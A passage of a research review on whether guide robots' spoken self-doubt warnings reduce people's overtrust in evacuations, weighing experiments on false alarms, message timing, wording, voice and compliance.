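The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared in the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which 80 other students could check a container before deciding. Each check took about eight seconds and kept them from their other task. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, most people checked nearly every one, and nobody ignored them wholesale. In a third experiment, each check took about 14 seconds, and only three of the 60 participants ignored more than 80% of alarms.

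This is encouraging for robot warnings, because a warning doesn't have to be right very often if people only need to look up in response. A visitor who can glance at an exit sign loses a couple of seconds to a false warning and benefits greatly from a true one. If smoke hides the signs, the visitor can judge the warning only by its record, as in the first experiment.

Checking alarms reduces how much other work people get done. Among people whose alarms were right half the time or less, those who could check them completed an average of about 61 chemical orders in the other task, compared with 75 for those who couldn't. Manzey and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that a heavy workload can make the cry-wolf effect much stronger, and a person escaping a burning building already has a lot to do.

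### False alarms and misses

When a robot warns people about its own errors, it may have to risk either false alarms or misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared these two kinds of mistake using a spoken alert. Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge, and pressed a key if it left a safe range. One group had no help. For the others, a synthetic voice said "one" when it detected a failure. The voice was perfect for one group. For another, it caught all 40 failures but also spoke on 32 of the 40 trials without one. For the last, it gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The two faulty aids were each right on 48 of the 80 trials, and participants knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

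| Aid | Time to respond to a true alert | Sensitivity (d′) in detecting failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s (same trials, no alert) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

People with the voice that often gave false alerts did worse than people who had no voice alerts. They still acted on 93% of its true alerts, but evidently only after checking the gauge, and they acted on 35% of its false ones. People still trusted the voice that missed most failures. When it gave an alert, everyone responded, and as fast as people with the perfect aid.

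False alarms also worsened steering while the voice was silent. This voice never missed a failure, so participants could have ignored the gauge until it spoke. But they steered worse during the silences than people with the perfect aid, which suggests they kept watching the gauge anyway. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to see the whole system as error-prone. Similarly, a visitor who hears too many needless warnings from a guide robot might stop believing its directions even when it gives no warning. That would lower compliance with good guidance as well as bad.

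The evidence on this wider damage is mixed. Manzey and colleagues found no sign of it. Their participants kept trusting the green light, which meant that a container was fine, even when most red lights were false. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that most studies in which false alarms did more harm than misses used difficult detection tasks, and cites a study with easy tasks in which both kinds of error had similar effects on trust. The consequences of the errors also differ. A false alarm might make a train brake unnecessarily, but a miss could kill someone. In an evacuation, it is less clear which error is worse, because a false warning can send a person away from the right exit.

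### A robot that always warns

A robot that said "I may be mistaken" at every junction would never give a wrong direction without a warning. But the warning would come before 100% of its wrong directions and 100% of its right ones, a ratio of 1, as with the unpredictive head-scratch. The statement would be true, but the visitor would learn nothing from it about this junction. If the robot is right nine times out of ten, only one in ten of its warnings would come before a wrong direction, the same proportion of correct warnings as the worst alarm in Manzey and colleagues' experiments.

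People may stop using a warning long before it becomes that unreliable. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed drivers short dashcam videos and measured how fast they spotted hazards. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and three quick beeps made people faster even though the beeps were missing on a fifth of the trials. In the second, half the videos were safe, and the beeps sometimes sounded during those too. The beeps no longer helped people detect hazards, whether they were right 80% or 50% of the time. Participants evidently heard them, because a beep during a safe video changed how quickly they answered.

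Warnings that are 80% reliable may still be useful in other settings. The drivers were alert and found about 93% of the hazards, so they needed little help, and the second experiment also had fewer hazards than the first. Song and Wolfe note that some driving-simulator studies did find benefits from imperfect warnings. Participants in several of those studies met eight false alarms or fewer, compared with at least 20 here, and the number of false alarms may wear people out as much as the proportion. People also forgive a false alarm more readily if they can see why it happened. If a robot warns that there is smoke on its camera and its guidance then turns out to be right, the warning was needless but understandable.

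### Hearing the warning once

Participants in an evacuation experiment can't learn what a warning predicts from a single emergency, so they have to rely on what they already know. They can infer some of this from the wording of a spoken warning. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) describes research by Bartneck and Moltchanova in which phrases such as "likely" corresponded systematically, though imperfectly, to numerical probabilities. But someone who understands "I may be mistaken" still doesn't know how often this robot says it.

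A single false alert can make people much slower to respond to the next one. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) had 80 people drive a simulator in which a voice or a dashboard message told them three times to make way for an emergency vehicle. For half the drivers, the first alert was false and no vehicle came. When the next alert was true, they held up the ambulance or police car by 8.45 seconds on average. Drivers whose first alert was true held it up by 1.58 seconds. By the third alert, when every driver had received one true alert and one false one, the averages were 3.95 and 3.6 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant.

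A simple model of learning gives much the same pattern. It assumes that drivers start as if they had already seen one true alert and one false one, then keep count. A driver with no experience expects an alert to be true half the time. This drops to a third after one false alert, and returns to a half after one of each. The order of events matters a great deal at first, when there is little to count, and hardly at all later.

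The results of a one-trial experiment, whether good or bad, are therefore hard to apply to a robot that people meet every day. People who heed its first warning may stop after hearing a dozen false ones, and people who ignore the first might heed later warnings after seeing two come true. Such an experiment would also judge participants somewhat unfairly if the robot warned and misled every one of them, because only the researchers would know that its warning was always right.

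Researchers could deal with this by first giving people some experience with the robot. It could lead them past ten junctions on an ordinary tour, make a few visible mistakes, and say "I may be mistaken." Half the participants would hear these words just before the mistakes, and the other half would hear them at random. Then the alarm would sound, and the robot would say the same words to everyone as it pointed to the wrong door.

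## Timing, wording, tone and salience

A warning can predict errors perfectly and still come too late, or be worded so that it reassures people when it should worry them. The designer of a guide robot has to decide when it warns people, what it says, what voice it uses and how noticeable the warning is. Researchers have varied most of these features, but mainly in messages meant to make people follow a machine. The results show when people pay attention to a robot's messages, but not that they would pay the same attention to a robot that casts doubt on its own directions.

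### On arrival or at the exit

The best evidence on timing comes from the virtual office, where most people refused to follow a robot in a fire if it had earlier taken a roundabout route to the meeting room. Robinette and colleagues gave other participants the same roundabout trip and had the robot try to regain their trust. For some, it displayed a message on arrival, either "I promise to be a better guide next time" or "I'm very sorry it took so long to get here." For others, it waited until the alarm had gone off and it was pointing to an unmarked exit, then promised to be a better guide "this time", apologised for the slow trip, or claimed "This exit is closer." Another group saw an empty speech bubble. All the messages appeared as text in bubbles above the robot, without sound.

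The counts in this table follow from the totals and p-values in the paper.

| Trip to the meeting room | Message | When it appeared | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | – | 40 of 56 (71%) |
| Roundabout | None | – | 14 of 58 (24%) |
| Roundabout | Promise | On arrival | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Roundabout | Apology | On arrival | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Roundabout | Empty bubble | In the emergency | 15 of 38 (39%) |
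| Roundabout | Apology | In the emergency | 21 of 34 (62%) |
| Roundabout | "This exit is closer" | In the emergency | 30 of 41 (73%) |
| Roundabout | Promise | In the emergency | 26 of 33 (79%) |

All three written messages in the emergency led significantly more people to follow the robot than no message did, but neither message on arrival did. Robinette and colleagues conclude that a robot should save its apology for the next time it needs someone's trust. The results for the promise support this well, since almost twice as many people followed the robot when it made the promise in the emergency as when it made it on arrival (p = 0.003). The results for the apology support it less well (p = 0.089). The messages on arrival may also have helped. Across both messages, 24 of 59 people followed the robot, compared with 14 of 58 who received no message (p ≈ 0.06).

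Forgetting probably doesn't explain the difference. Between the two moments, participants only answered a question about the robot's guidance and read a short announcement of the fire. The researchers also excluded the 29% of participants who couldn't pick the robot's message from a list afterwards. They suggest instead that a promise about "next time" is weak because next time may never come, whereas "this time" refers to a choice the person is making now. If that's right, "I sometimes make mistakes" would be a weaker warning than "I may be wrong about this door", even with the same timing.

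When the robot apologised during the emergency, 62% of people followed it, even though the apology reminded them, just as they were choosing an exit, that it had already guided them badly. That reminder could have worked as an error warning and pushed the share of followers below 24%, but there is no sign in these results that it put people off. The fairer comparison is with the empty bubble, where 39% followed, and that difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.06). The robot apologised for an old mistake and expressed no doubt about the exit, so the result doesn't show that "I may be mistaken" would attract followers. But a designer who softens a warning with "Sorry about earlier" could make the robot more persuasive when it is wrong.

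In *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, Nayyar and Wagner (2018) repeated the comparison and found a similar difference. When the robot tried to repair trust on arrival, 23% of people followed it, compared with 70% when it did so during the emergency. Nayyar and Wagner then changed one thing at a time to find out why.

One change was to shorten the survey between the message on arrival and the emergency. The share who followed the robot rose from 23% to 33% when the message came on arrival and fell from 70% to 58% when it came during the emergency. Nayyar and Wagner take this as evidence that people's memories of both the message and the mistake fade quickly. They may be right, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.32 and 0.33).

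Removing the emergency had a much larger effect. When the researchers asked people to leave the building and hid the timer, 42% followed the robot after the message on arrival and 50% after the later one. The gap shrank from 47 percentage points to 8. Nayyar and Wagner suggest that an emergency narrows people's attention to little besides the robot and its speech bubble, so they give the message a great deal of weight. Alternatively, people with no reason to hurry may not have cared much which way they went, so no message could have changed much.

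On either account, a late warning seems more likely than an early one to work for a visitor in a fire. It would reach people when they are attending to the robot and have a decision to make, whereas the announcement in the Georgia Tech building that the robot was broken came minutes before the smoke. But the late messages encouraged people to follow a robot that was right in front of them. Heeding a warning would be harder, because people would have to give up their guide and find another way out, and in the virtual office they would have had 30 seconds to do it.

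### Admitting fallibility at the start

A robot could also give a general warning before the task begins. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had robots do this in two experiments, with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online.

Participants controlled a simulated armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they chose again before deciding whether to fire a missile. Participants never learned whether their answers or the robot's were correct.

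At the start, the robot explained that it could make mistakes and that the final decisions belonged to the participant. When it disagreed with them, people still reversed their judgement 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% for initial answers to 53.8% for final answers after a disagreement in the first experiment. In the second, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance.

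UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the university's account of the research, reports that robots swayed people "despite being told" that the advice could be wrong. Every version of the robot gave this warning in the same introduction, even a box-like machine that showed its later opinions as text. The effect of the warning is therefore unknown, as is the effect of the robot's admissions in the virtual crisis. The experiments do show that much overtrust can remain after a robot says aloud at the start that it can be wrong.

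Giving in was also less foolish than it looks from the headline figures. In the first experiment, people who changed their answers had rated their initial confidence at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who held firm. In the second, participants rated the robot's ability at the task well above their own. Under the rule at the junction, *r* was still higher than *s*. The notice told them that the robot could be wrong, as almost any adviser can be, but not that it was guessing.

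The robot's later remarks may also have weakened its introduction, in which it said once that it was fallible. It then contradicted people about six times with lines such as "I don't agree." A visitor who hears a general caution in the lobby and then confident directions at every corridor is in a similar position.

### "20% wrong" or "80% correct"

Two phrasings of the same information can lead people to different choices. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested this with 175 students who classified pictures of tissue samples for an invented disease. Each sample had dark and light cells, and the majority colour determined the diagnosis. The AI recommendation shown above the picture was right for 50 samples and wrong for the other 10, all of which had the same mix of colours.

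One group read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. Two further experiments, with adults recruited online, used a more general warning. Everyone read that AI could help to reduce human error, and one group also read that such systems "are not infallible" and could be biased. After 60 samples, people classified 25 more without the AI.

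| Experiment | What people read | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on the same kind of sample, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

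The paper's abstract reports that people followed the guidance less when the wording stressed the risk of error than when it stressed accuracy. The averages fall in that order, but the difference between the two wordings was far from significant (p = 0.997 in the second half of the assisted task). The only significant difference between groups was in that second half, when people who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people who read nothing. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that telling people about errors helps, but hardly any that the choice between these wordings matters. Earlier results are mixed. According to Vicente and Matute, one team found that the framing changed how people used a diagnostic aid, while another found that people accepted less advice after either kind of figure.

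The general warning also had mixed results. It clearly helped in the second experiment (p = 0.005) but had no significant effect in the third while the AI was advising people. Averaged over both experiments, people made these errors about 24% of the time with the warning and 32% without it. That would be a useful reduction, but most of it comes from one experiment. Vicente and Matute also credit the warning with protecting people once the AI was off in the third experiment. Their reason is that the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never had the AI, while the warned group didn't. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other.

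In the first experiment, people did equally well on the other samples, where the AI was right, whatever they had read. A guide robot's warning should likewise not make people do worse when the robot is right. But people in the experiment could safely ignore the AI, since anyone could see from the picture which colour was in the majority. People without the AI got 96% of the difficult samples right. A visitor in a smoky corridor has no such picture, and might reject good guidance along with bad.

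People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy also don't explain who followed it. In the first experiment, the AI was wrong 16.7% of the time. Students who had read nothing about its accuracy guessed 22%, which was the closest estimate, but they copied its errors most. Those who had read "20% wrong" guessed 27%, and those who had read "80% correct" guessed 35%. The "20% wrong" statement may have worked by prompting people to check the pictures rather than by teaching them how often the AI failed.

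### Numbers that make advice more convincing

A robot could state its doubt as a number. In *Expressions of robot confidence and their effect on trust and acceptance* (2021), 26 people played the shell game, in which players track an object hidden under one of several moving cups. A small humanoid robot called Milo recommended an answer. Participants were more likely to trust it when it said something like "I am 95% confident" than when it said "I am very confident."

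This is one of the few comparisons of wording in a robot's speech, but both phrases express confidence. The number may have made Milo sound as though it had calculated something. If so, "I am 60% sure" might also earn more trust than "I am not very sure", which would make it a weaker warning despite being more exact. But the number could also strengthen the warning, because 60% is hard to mistake for near certainty. The experiment is small and doesn't settle this.

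There is much better evidence that some expressions of uncertainty make advice slightly more persuasive. Gaertig and Simmons, in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, ran 12 studies with 17,615 people, most of whom predicted the results of sports games for small cash bonuses. Each person made a prediction, then saw one from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only a best guess, such as a combined score of 45 points for two American football teams. Others also saw a confidence interval, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

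People were about three percentage points more likely to choose the advice over their own prediction when it came with an interval. The effect was in this direction in nine of the ten sports studies and significant in five. The effect didn't depend on how good the advice was. In some conditions the researchers had made the advice partly or wholly random, so people who followed it because of the interval did worse than if they had kept their own prediction.

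Gaertig and Simmons offer two explanations. An adviser who admits that the future is uncertain may seem more credible, and an interval lets people see that their own guess is unreasonable if it falls outside the range. Only the first could apply to a robot at a junction, since there is no range of values between left and right. The effect was also small, at three points, and was measured on people sitting comfortably at a computer, so I wouldn't expect it to change the outcome of many evacuations. But it does count against the assumption that any mention of uncertainty makes people less willing to follow advice.

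The medical warning that "20% of the recommendations are wrong" draws attention to failures, while the confidence intervals draw attention to a best guess that people can still follow. A robot that says "I am fairly sure it's left, though I can't be certain" also gives people a guess to follow. If a designer wants people to stop and look, "This may be the wrong way" seems safer because, like the medical warning, it draws attention to the possible error. It also helps to mention the alternative, as the written message in the pothole experiment did and the falling tone couldn't.

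Other wording changes may matter less. Arlinghaus, Straßmann and Dix (2024), in *A Robot's Moral Advice Is Not Appreciated*, compared social with functional phrasing among 317 people and found that the phrasing did not affect whether their decisions depended on the robot's recommendation. By contrast, the 80 participants in *In the same boat* responded differently to a robot's suggestions when it referred to the surroundings and to what had already been said. Those references suggested that the robot could perceive the situation and had learned from it. A warning that mentions smoke or a blocked door could give the same impression, which would be a problem if it also made the robot's directions more convincing.

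### The voice that gives the warning

Becker, Braach and colleagues (2025) studied tone of voice in *Influence of Robots’ Voice Naturalness on Trust and Compliance*. They had 68 people play the guessing game Battleship with a robot assistant that repeatedly gave bad advice. The robot spoke in either a natural or a mechanical voice. The researchers had picked these voices with the help of 60 other people.

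Becker and colleagues found that participants considered the robot with the natural voice safer and were more likely to rely on it despite its repeated mistakes. They also conclude that natural voices might not lead to over-reliance, which is hard to reconcile with that result. They treat accepting the robot's advice as a sign of trust and response time as a sign of compliance, whereas this report counts accepting advice as compliance. Their finding that the voice affected compliance but not trust is therefore weaker evidence about whether people follow bad directions than it appears.

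Other experiments point to a modest effect. In a general knowledge quiz, Schreuter found that people changed their answers to match a virtual assistant more often when it had a human voice than when it used text. In the drone simulation by Holbrook and colleagues, two of the online robots looked identical, but one talked to participants throughout and the other gave its opinions in a text box. People reversed their judgements 68.9% of the time when the talking robot disagreed and 65.1% when the other did.

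In all these experiments the voice delivered advice, so it is unclear how the same voice would affect a warning. A warm, natural voice might make "I may be mistaken" more believable, but it would also do this for "Follow me", so a robot that uses one voice for both could gain nothing overall. The robot could instead give directions by pointing and speak only to give warnings, or it could use a plain mechanical voice for directions and a natural one for warnings. Both ideas need testing, because a sudden change of voice might confuse people.

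### Getting noticed

The salience of an audible warning depends partly on its loudness and pitch and partly on background noise. Other sounds can mask a warning, making it harder to hear, especially when they contain similar frequencies. A fire alarm could mask a spoken warning badly. Suppose a robot's voice reaches 65 decibels at one metre. In the open, sound loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a visitor four metres away would hear the voice at 53 decibels. If the alarm reaches the visitor at 75 decibels, the voice is 22 decibels quieter, and matching the alarm would take over a hundred times the loudspeaker power. Indoors, reflections from the walls would make the voice fade less with distance. Even so, it would be easier to have the robot wait until the visitor is close, or speak in the gaps between bursts of the alarm.

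People tend to hear a sound as more urgent when it is louder, higher or repeated faster. That helps when the right response is to hurry, but an error warning is meant to make people pause and look around. A shrill beep in the middle of an evacuation might make them rush after the robot instead. A falling tone sounds less urgent but is easier to miss. A louder warning also makes every false alarm more annoying.

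We have found no experiment that varied the loudness, pitch or urgency of a guide robot's error warning. The nearest evidence comes from Nayyar and Wagner, who varied how long the robot's silent speech bubble stayed up in the emergency. The bubble drew 70% of people when it stayed up for as long as the robot was in view, 68% when it lasted five seconds and 53% when it lasted three. They conclude that a message works only if people have time to read it and take it in. That is plausible, but with about 30 people in each group, the difference between 70% and 53% could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.18).

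The researchers excluded 234 of the 523 people who gave valid responses (45%) because they couldn't correctly identify the robot's message afterwards. The message had appeared in a bubble above the robot they had been following. Some may have read it and forgotten it, and those who saw it for three seconds had little chance to study it. Even so, a spoken warning lasts no longer than the shortest of these bubbles, and a real evacuation would include people who missed it. Repeating the warning until the visitor has passed the junction would be a simple precaution.

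The empty speech bubble attracted attention without telling anyone anything, and 39% of people followed the robot, compared with 24% when there was no bubble. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.11), but if it is real, drawing attention to the robot made people more likely to follow it instead of the exit sign. Sound coming from a robot also draws people's eyes to it. Many of the people in the smoke-filled hallway had been looking at the robot and never saw the sign, so a louder warning from the robot could make even more people miss it. A loudspeaker beside the exit, or a light that flashes over it when the robot's uncertainty is high, would draw attention to the exit instead.

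| Variable | Best evidence | Tested with an audible robot warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Robinette and colleagues and Nayyar and Wagner: attempts to repair trust drew more followers in the emergency than before it | No. The messages were written and meant to raise trust |
| Wording | Vicente and Matute: mentioning AI errors reduced following in two of three experiments, with no clear difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" | No. The warnings were on a screen and about an AI |
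| Tone | Becker and colleagues: people were more likely to rely on a natural voice despite bad advice | No. The robot spoke, but it gave advice |
| Salience | Nayyar and Wagner: 45% of people couldn't identify the robot's message afterwards | No. The messages were silent |

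## Why a warning that is heard may change nothing

Suppose a guide robot warns a visitor at the junction, in plain words and loudly enough. The visitor hears "This may be the wrong way", understands it, and follows the robot left anyway. The warning may have lowered the visitor's confidence in the robot, but not enough to change the decision. The visitor may have seen no other way out, or may have followed out of politeness or obedience. Or the warning may have reduced the visitor's trust less than it otherwise would have, because the sound of the robot's voice restored some of it.

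### The warning moves belief too little

Suppose a visitor at the junction gives the robot a 95% chance of being right (*r*) and puts the chance of being right alone at 50% (*s*). A warning then cuts *r* to 70%, so the visitor's estimate of the risk that the robot is wrong rises sixfold, from 5% to 30%. But 70% is still more than 50%, so under the rule the visitor still follows the robot, and a camera in the corridor would record no effect.

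A warning would have to be extremely good to reverse this decision. The visitor starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the robot is right, so by Bayes' rule a warning brings the odds down to evens only if it is 19 times as likely before a wrong direction as before a right one. A robot that warned before 80% of its wrong directions could then warn before no more than about 4% of its right ones, and the visitor would have to know these rates. The warning that leaves the visitor at 70% is about eight times as likely before a wrong direction. It would be enough to reverse the decision of someone who knew the building and put *s* at 80%.

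The visitor could also stop and look around, which requires much less doubt than leaving the robot. *Voicing Uncertainty* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) used a decision with the same structure. Participants read or heard an uncertain temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $3,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least a third. For the visitor, suppose that looking around takes 10 seconds and always reveals the right exit, while following a wrong direction wastes 60 seconds. Looking is then worthwhile whenever the robot has more than a one-in-six chance of being wrong. The warning raises the visitor's estimate of that chance from 5% to 30%, well past the threshold. So a warning that is too weak to make people leave the robot could still give them good reason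 to stop and look around.

People seem to start with a high opinion of machine advice and revise it slowly. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. Some chatbots had a record of always arguing for the right answer, and others of always arguing for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot with the good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the chatbot with the good record persuaded them 38% of the time and the one with the bad record 48%, even though the consent form had mentioned that the study involved some deception. A chatbot that can argue for five minutes has more ways to persuade than a robot pointing its arm, and none of these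 chatbots gave a warning. But a visitor at a junction gets no feedback either, so the warning alone would have to lower their trust in the robot.

If this explanation is correct, people who follow the robot despite a warning should think it less likely to be right than people who heard no warning do, but still more likely to be right than they are themselves.

### No other way in sight

Someone who has noticed only one way out may believe every word of the warning and still follow the robot.

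Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, tested how much people notice while they follow a robot. They recruited students in a university library to test a robot's navigation by following it and delivering a package at each of three stops. On one route, the last stop was in a computer lab, beside an emergency exit. The student had to look around for the office where the package belonged. The robot either just beeped at each stop or also said where the package should go. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed the exit.

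Participants noticed it in 6 of the 14 trials with the beeping robot and in none of the 6 with the talking one. Each trial involved one student or a pair of friends. Washburn and colleagues conclude that a more engaging robot narrows people's attention, and that a robot guiding an evacuation would probably stop people from noticing their surroundings.

The groups are too small to support that conclusion, since a difference this large could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11). They also weren't equally busy. The student delivered no packages in 7 of the 14 trials with the beeping robot, compared with 1 of the 6 with the talking robot. The talking robot told people which office to look for, so the errand itself may have held their attention. One group left a package against the emergency exit and still didn't report noticing it, so it's unclear what the question measured.

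In 14 of 20 trials overall, people didn't report a marked exit right next to them, in a library with no smoke and no emergency. According to Washburn and colleagues, only a third of the participants in the smoke-filled office had noticed the doorway they came in through.

The students didn't do everything the robot seemed to want. On another route, it led them to double doors with a sign saying an alarm would sound if they opened. Nobody opened them, even when the robot waited there for a minute. When it nudged the doors, all three students who saw this thought it was malfunctioning, and one ran back to tell the experimenter. This may show a limit to compliance, or the students may not have understood the request, since on this route the robot only beeped and students said they weren't sure what it wanted. In a separate test at another door, people didn't understand until the robot said "please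 open the door for me." The sign on the double doors also warned of a definite and embarrassing consequence.

If people follow a robot because they see no alternative, a warning should make them hesitate and look for another exit, and those who find one should be the most likely to stop following. Researchers could check this in the virtual building that Holbrook and colleagues use for their simulated shootings. The headset records whether participants see the exits, how long they look at the robot and how much they look around.

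### Following without trusting

A warning is meant to lower trust, so it may not affect someone who follows the robot for another reason. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers usually ask people whether they complied because they trusted the robot, and people tend to agree. In their own study, they asked "Why did you comply?" instead.

In the first study, 46 people at a university watched videos of robots they had never encountered. One was a TIAGo, which has a humanlike upper body, and the other was a Turtlebot, a small box on wheels. In the fire scenario, the robot announced that this was not a drill and asked the viewer to follow it to the assembly point.

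| What the robot asked for | Would comply with the TIAGo | Would comply with the Turtlebot |
|---|---|---|
| Follow it during a fire alarm | 93% | 79% |
| Put some identification on its back | 25% | 38% |
| Unplug another robot's internet cable | 66% | 88% |

Viewers often judged the robot by its looks. Some found the broad-shouldered TIAGo professional, like a police officer or a guide, and doubted that the little Turtlebot could do the job in a fire. Others made up a purpose for the robot or compared it with robots from films. In a later online study, 47 of 50 people said they would follow a robot in the fire scenario. A typical answer was "my only option is to follow". Another person would rather take the chance that the robot belonged to the organisation than the chance of being in a fire.

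Weerawardhana and colleagues argue that following a robot shows trust only if people feel both at risk and free to choose, and that people in a fire may not feel free. This is a fair criticism of the evacuation experiments, although their own evidence is what people said they would do after watching a video or reading a scenario. But "my only option is to follow" describes a lack of alternatives, and under the decision rule people should take a chance on the robot when *s* is low. To show that people have some other motive, we need cases where they follow a robot even though they can see a better option.

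*Perception is Only Real When Shared* describes a game in which a brick of the highest possible value lay in plain view. When a humanoid robot pointed to a hidden brick instead, people took the hidden one about 30% of the time, even though it could not have been worth more. The paper attributes this to overtrust, but also suggests that people were being kind to the robot.

Some people in a mock kitchen used a wrong ingredient from a robot even after pointing out the mistake. Karli, Cao and Huang (2023), in *What If It Is Wrong*, had a robot arm hand people the ingredients for two recipes shown on a screen. For some people the robot was a supervisor that gave step-by-step instructions, and for others it was a subordinate that waited for requests. It handed over one wrong ingredient in each recipe, such as a mushroom instead of a sausage. Nobody used the wrong ingredient from the subordinate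 robot, but people used the supervisor's in 9 of 30 trials. In four of those trials, the person hadn't noticed the mistake. In the other five, the person had remarked on it aloud but cooked with the ingredient anyway.

Karli and colleagues attribute this to obedience, but they acknowledge that people may have assumed the supervisor robot was an expert. They also left out five people who didn't see it as in charge, which may have raised the 30%.

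This experiment also included a spoken error warning. In the second recipe, three seconds after handing over the wrong ingredient, the robot said "Oops. I think I made a mistake." It then promised to do better or explained what had gone wrong. Of the nine cases, eight came from the first recipe, when the robot said nothing about its mistake, and one came from the second. The same 15 people took part in both recipes, and chance would rarely produce a drop this large (p ≈ 0.04 at most).

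This is encouraging, but everyone first did the recipe without the warning, and seeing one mistake may have made them more careful. Conditions were also ideal for a warning, because the right ingredient was on the screen. Karli and colleagues think the robot's admission settled the doubts of people who were already second-guessing themselves. If so, a warning could work quite well against obedience, since it comes from the authority people are obeying.

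People in experiments have an added motive to comply because they want to be good participants. Washburn and colleagues compare volunteering for a study to agreeing to a small request, which makes people more willing to agree to a bigger one. In the experiment they cite, people who had first answered a telephone survey were twice as likely to let a survey team into their homes for two hours. *A Matter of Height* (2025) shows one way to weaken this motive. The researchers told participants that the experiment was over before a robot came in with a tablet and invited them to fill in a 300-question questionnaire. An evacuation study could likewise sound the alarm after participants had collected their money and were leaving.

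If such motives matter, some people will say that the robot is probably wrong, point to a better exit, and follow the robot anyway. A warning that only makes the robot less believable wouldn't stop them. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), in its review of earlier research, mentions a study in which a robot's credibility made no difference to compliance, and describes the results on robots' authority as mixed.

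### A voice that wins back trust

A spoken warning about a robot's limits should lower people's trust in it, but the warning also shows that the robot can talk, which may raise their trust.

The evidence for this comes from two online experiments with 227 people, reported in *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (Krantz, Balkenius and Johansson, 2022). Participants watched a video in which someone held up an object to a humanoid robot called Epi. The working robot turned to look at the object, and the faulty one looked in a random direction. In the first experiment the robot then recited facts about the object in a computerised voice, and in the second it stayed silent.

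When the robot was silent, people's trust changed significantly less favourably if it was faulty than if it worked (p < 0.05). When it talked, the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.179). Krantz and colleagues conclude that speech almost completely prevented the loss of trust. People also thought the talking robots were more intelligent. Even the faulty talking robot scored 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the silent robot that worked.

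That conclusion is stronger than the results support. Finding a significant difference in one experiment but not in the other doesn't show that speech changed anything, and the paper reports no direct test of whether it did. The two experiments also used different people, with average ages of 27 and 39, and different cover stories. Those who heard the robot talk believed that the researchers were comparing voices, so they may have paid little attention to where it was looking. A robot that recites correct facts has also shown some competence, whatever its voice is like. In a later book chapter, Krantz, Balkenius and Johansson (2023) suggest that speech may make a robot seem more like a living being, and that people then judge the robot more leniently.

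A robot can also raise trust by speaking about its own errors. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve shape puzzles with a robot that sometimes put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. After some of these failures, it said "Something might have gone wrong with me", apologised and asked the person to fix anything that needed fixing. People then rated it as significantly more trustworthy than when it said nothing (p < 0.001), on questions about how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled it was. The apology may account for some of this increase, and the robot admitted the error after making it, when there was no guidance left to ignore.

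A spoken warning could partly cancel itself if hearing the robot talk makes people trust it more. In an invented example, a visitor gives a silent robot an 85% chance of being right and a talking one 95%. A warning that is eight times as likely before a wrong direction as before a right one would cut the first estimate to about 41% and the second to about 70%. With *s* at 50%, the visitor would heed the warning on a screen but ignore the same words spoken aloud. This could happen only with a robot that was otherwise silent, because a robot that had already been talking would have raised the visitor's estimate before the warning.

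Nobody seems to have shown this with a warning, and some results suggest the opposite. In the road-salting experiment, Stokes and colleagues found that people didn't trust spoken forecasts more than written ones, although earlier work had suggested they would. Participants did make riskier decisions after hearing a forecast than after reading one, even though the voice slowed down on words like "might". In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), people said they trusted a robot more when its feedback was visual than when it was auditory (p = 0.001).

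The kitchen experiment is the best evidence that people can trust a robot more and still heed its warning. Between the first recipe and the second, average trust in the supervisor robot rose by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, while people almost stopped using its wrong ingredients. They seem to have believed the robot when it admitted its mistake, and to have thought better of it for doing so.

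### Telling the explanations apart

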